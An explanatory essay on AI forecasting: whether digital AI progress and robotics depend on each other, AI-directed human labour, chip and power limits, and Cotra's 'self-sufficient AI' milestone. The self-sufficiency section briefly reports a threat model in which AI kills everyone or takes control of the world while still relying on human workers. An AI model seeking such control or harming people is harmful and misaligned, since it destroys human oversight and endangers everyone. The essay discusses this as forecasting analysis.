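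A forecaster can expect long timelines and still think digital and physical capabilities depend on each other. Erdil thinks large economic gains require chips, data, factories and research to grow together. He told Patel that a huge complex of robot factories in the desert is more plausible than an explosion in software alone. If he is right, digital and physical progress will both take longer than many people expect, but fast progress in one will be good evidence of fast progress in the other.

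### AI that directs human workers

Robots may matter less in the short term if AI can tell people what to do. Forethought expects AI-directed labour to come before fully automated factories, because it needs only digital advances. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch them and give advice in real time. Forethought estimates the gain in physical output like this:

| Source of the gain | Increase |
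|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times |
| More people doing manual work | about 2 times |
| Total | about 10 times |

The factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds down. But this assumes that four times as much effective labour produces four times as much output, even with the same machines and buildings. Erdil told Patel that the elasticity of output with respect to labour is about 0.6, meaning that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. With that elasticity, four times the labour gives 4^0.6 = 2.3 times the output, and the total gain is about sevenfold.

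The threefold gain from better organisation is also uncertain, because it comes from comparing top firms with average ones, and top firms may have better equipment and locations as well as better managers. The doubling in worker productivity needs more evidence too. In the biology trial with novices, the estimated benefit of AI guidance was modest and could have been zero.

Even a doubling of output would be a large economic change, and it would not require better robots. Erdil adds that if AI automated remote work first, software engineers could move into physical jobs. Those jobs would pay much more than they do now, because machines still could not do them, and total output would rise. A forecast can therefore place economic growth much earlier than capable robots, if people are willing to retrain and take instructions from an AI.

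### AI that sustains itself

A forecast of AI that could survive without people can't assume that human workers will do the physical work. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a clearer milestone than AGI. AI systems would reach it when they and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely, even if every person had died. At first they could run more copies by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, produce chips, build power stations and repair all their equipment.

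Cotra thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She cares about the milestone because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also end its own existence. She adds that AI might still take control of the world while depending on people for some physical work, so a long wait for robots does not rule out that danger.

In the Asterisk conversation, she says she expects companies to automate the software and physical sides in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent, so her ten-year forecast does not assume that digital AGI must come before advances in robotics. She also thinks AI might develop small, biologically inspired machines that replace conventional robots. Her forecast could therefore still come true if progress on humanoids is slow, but it would then depend on a technology that nobody has built.

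Lee agrees that a society run by AI and staffed by people with cameras and earpieces could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. But Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could be enough alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks it would take many more because the work is spread across so many sites, each of which needs someone there. For example, if an AI economy had 20,000 mines, plants and stretches of cable, and each needed five people to cover every shift, it would need 100,000 people even if robots did 99% of the work at every site.

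Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, everyone else might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that AI companies would already have trained their systems on such valuable work, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by experiment. This part of the dispute is as much about digital skill as about robots, because an AI with perfect robotic hands would still need to know which settings a machine requires.

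Lee said that rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots, even ones with mediocre hands, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments are growing that fast, but few of the robots do physical work, and Lee was interested in robots that replace workers. Cotra would track how many people the AI supply chain still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions. That number would be more informative than shipments, but nobody seems to have measured it.

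### How physical limits slow digital progress

Digital progress also depends on physical progress. AI needs chips and electricity, and research in fields such as biology needs laboratories. If these expand slowly, digital AI may slow down too. People already build chip factories and power stations without humanoid robots, so digital progress depends on physical production in general. Robots matter when a shortage of labour limits construction.

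In the interview with Patel, Erdil's colleague Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over about a decade, and that each major new ability had taken about three. He thought three or four more orders of magnitude were possible before computing took up a substantial share of world output. On those figures, AI could gain about one more major ability before further growth in computing requires a much larger economy or better chips.

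An economy that doubled every year would grow tenfold in 3.3 years. At today's rate, which Binder describes as a doubling every few decades, the same growth would take about a century. Better chips make the limit less severe. Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed budget would buy ten times as much in less than seven years, even if the economy didn't grow. Slow physical automation would therefore slow digital progress but not stop it.

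How much a chip shortage would slow AI progress depends on how much researchers need chips. Patel described an informal survey in which AI researchers said they would make about a third of their normal progress with a thirtieth of their computing power. If progress is proportional to *C*^*a*, where *C* is computing power, these answers give *a* = ln 3 / ln 30 = 0.32. Doubling the chips would then speed up research by only 25%. Erdil objected that a researcher who loses chips can still use discoveries made by others who have them, so the survey probably understates the effect on the whole industry.

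Chip production is already under strain. Cotra told Asterisk that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected within a year or two. That shortfall gives companies a strong reason to automate its factories. Lee was less sure that automation would help much. He suspected that most routine work there was already automated, and that the real shortage was of specialists who know how to fix particular machines.

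Digital progress also depends on physical construction, which is another reason for forecasters to doubt that digital and physical capabilities are independent. A long delay in building power stations should push back the expected date of digital AGI, and with it the date of any robots that need digital AGI first. Someone who predicts decades of rapid digital progress is also implicitly predicting a good deal of physical construction.

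### Which forecasts need robots

| Forecast | What it needs from the physical world |
|---|---|
| AI automates software engineering | Chips and power that people supply |
| AI automates AI research | Chips and power, possibly many more of both |
| AI automates all remote work | Chips and power, and machines to operate if remote operation counts |
| AI multiplies output by directing people | Human hands, tools and materials |
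| AI automates all labour | Robots that do every manual job more cheaply than people |
| AI sustains itself | Robots, mines, chip factories and power stations that run without people |

Forecasts in the first two rows can change a great deal without any news about robots. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take people 24 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she raised her prediction to more than 100 hours. She had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Other forecasters had told her this seemed a bit high, but after the new result she thought it was about right.

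The same result should affect the last two rows less. Full automation of labour and self-sufficient AI need both digital and physical capability, so neither can arrive before the slower of the two. If robots are slower, better software brings these dates forward only as far as it speeds up robots, factories or repairs. A forecaster who expects robots to arrive last should leave both dates unchanged if the multiplier is one, but could move them forward by years if it is four.
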